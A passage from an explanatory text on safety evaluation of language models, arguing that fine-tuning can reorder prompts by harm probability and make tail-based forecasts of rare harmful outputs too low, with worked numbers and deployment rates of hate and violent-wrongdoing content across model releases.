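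A constant reward gap also keeps the prompts in the same order, but the line is no longer straight. If the update divided every harm probability in the example by 100, the true value for one prompt in 100,000 would be 0.00017, but a new line through the values for one in 100 and one in 1,000 would predict 0.0004.

If reward gaps differ between prompts, fine-tuning can change how the prompts rank by harm probability. Suppose harmful responses to prompt A all score 4 points below harmless ones, while the gap on prompt B is 0.5 points. At β = 0.25, the KL-regularised optimum lowers the harm probability of A from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁹ and that of B from 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The update therefore takes A from a thousand times more likely than B to produce harm to more than a thousand times less likely.

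Such an update can also turn a harmless gap in the test set into a serious one. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a group with a harm probability of 0.01. The original forecast of 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be about right, even if the test missed this group. If the update then divided the harm probability of all other prompts by 100 but left this group unchanged, the forecast from a new test that missed the group would be 0.0004, about 25 times too low.

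This is an inference from the odds formula. None of these researchers fitted a tail to one model, updated the model and checked whether the old forecast still held. Schwarzer and Niekum reach a similar conclusion by reasoning. They argue that training can reduce the risk from common prompts more than the risk from a rare group, which makes forecasts worse even as average safety improves. Their experiments confirm that fine-tuning can change the shape of a tail, but they used training designed to do that.

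OpenAI's data offer indirect support. The table shows how often two kinds of prohibited content appeared per 100,000 replies in real use, as measured by Williams and colleagues:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

Whether hate or violent wrongdoing was more common changed with every release. New user behaviour cannot fully explain the first reversal, because GPT-5.1 also produced more hate than violent wrongdoing (20.2 against 14.3) when it answered conversations from the GPT-5 deployment. However, hate and violent wrongdoing are types of output, not individual prompts, and each release combined many changes to the model.

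A tester could check for reordering by measuring the same prompts before and after an update and comparing how they rank by risk. The new test set should also include prompts that looked safe before, since some of them may now be among the riskiest. A collection of prompts that drew harmful outputs from earlier models would miss these, which may be one reason OpenAI's standard tests predicted changes less well than a random sample of conversations.
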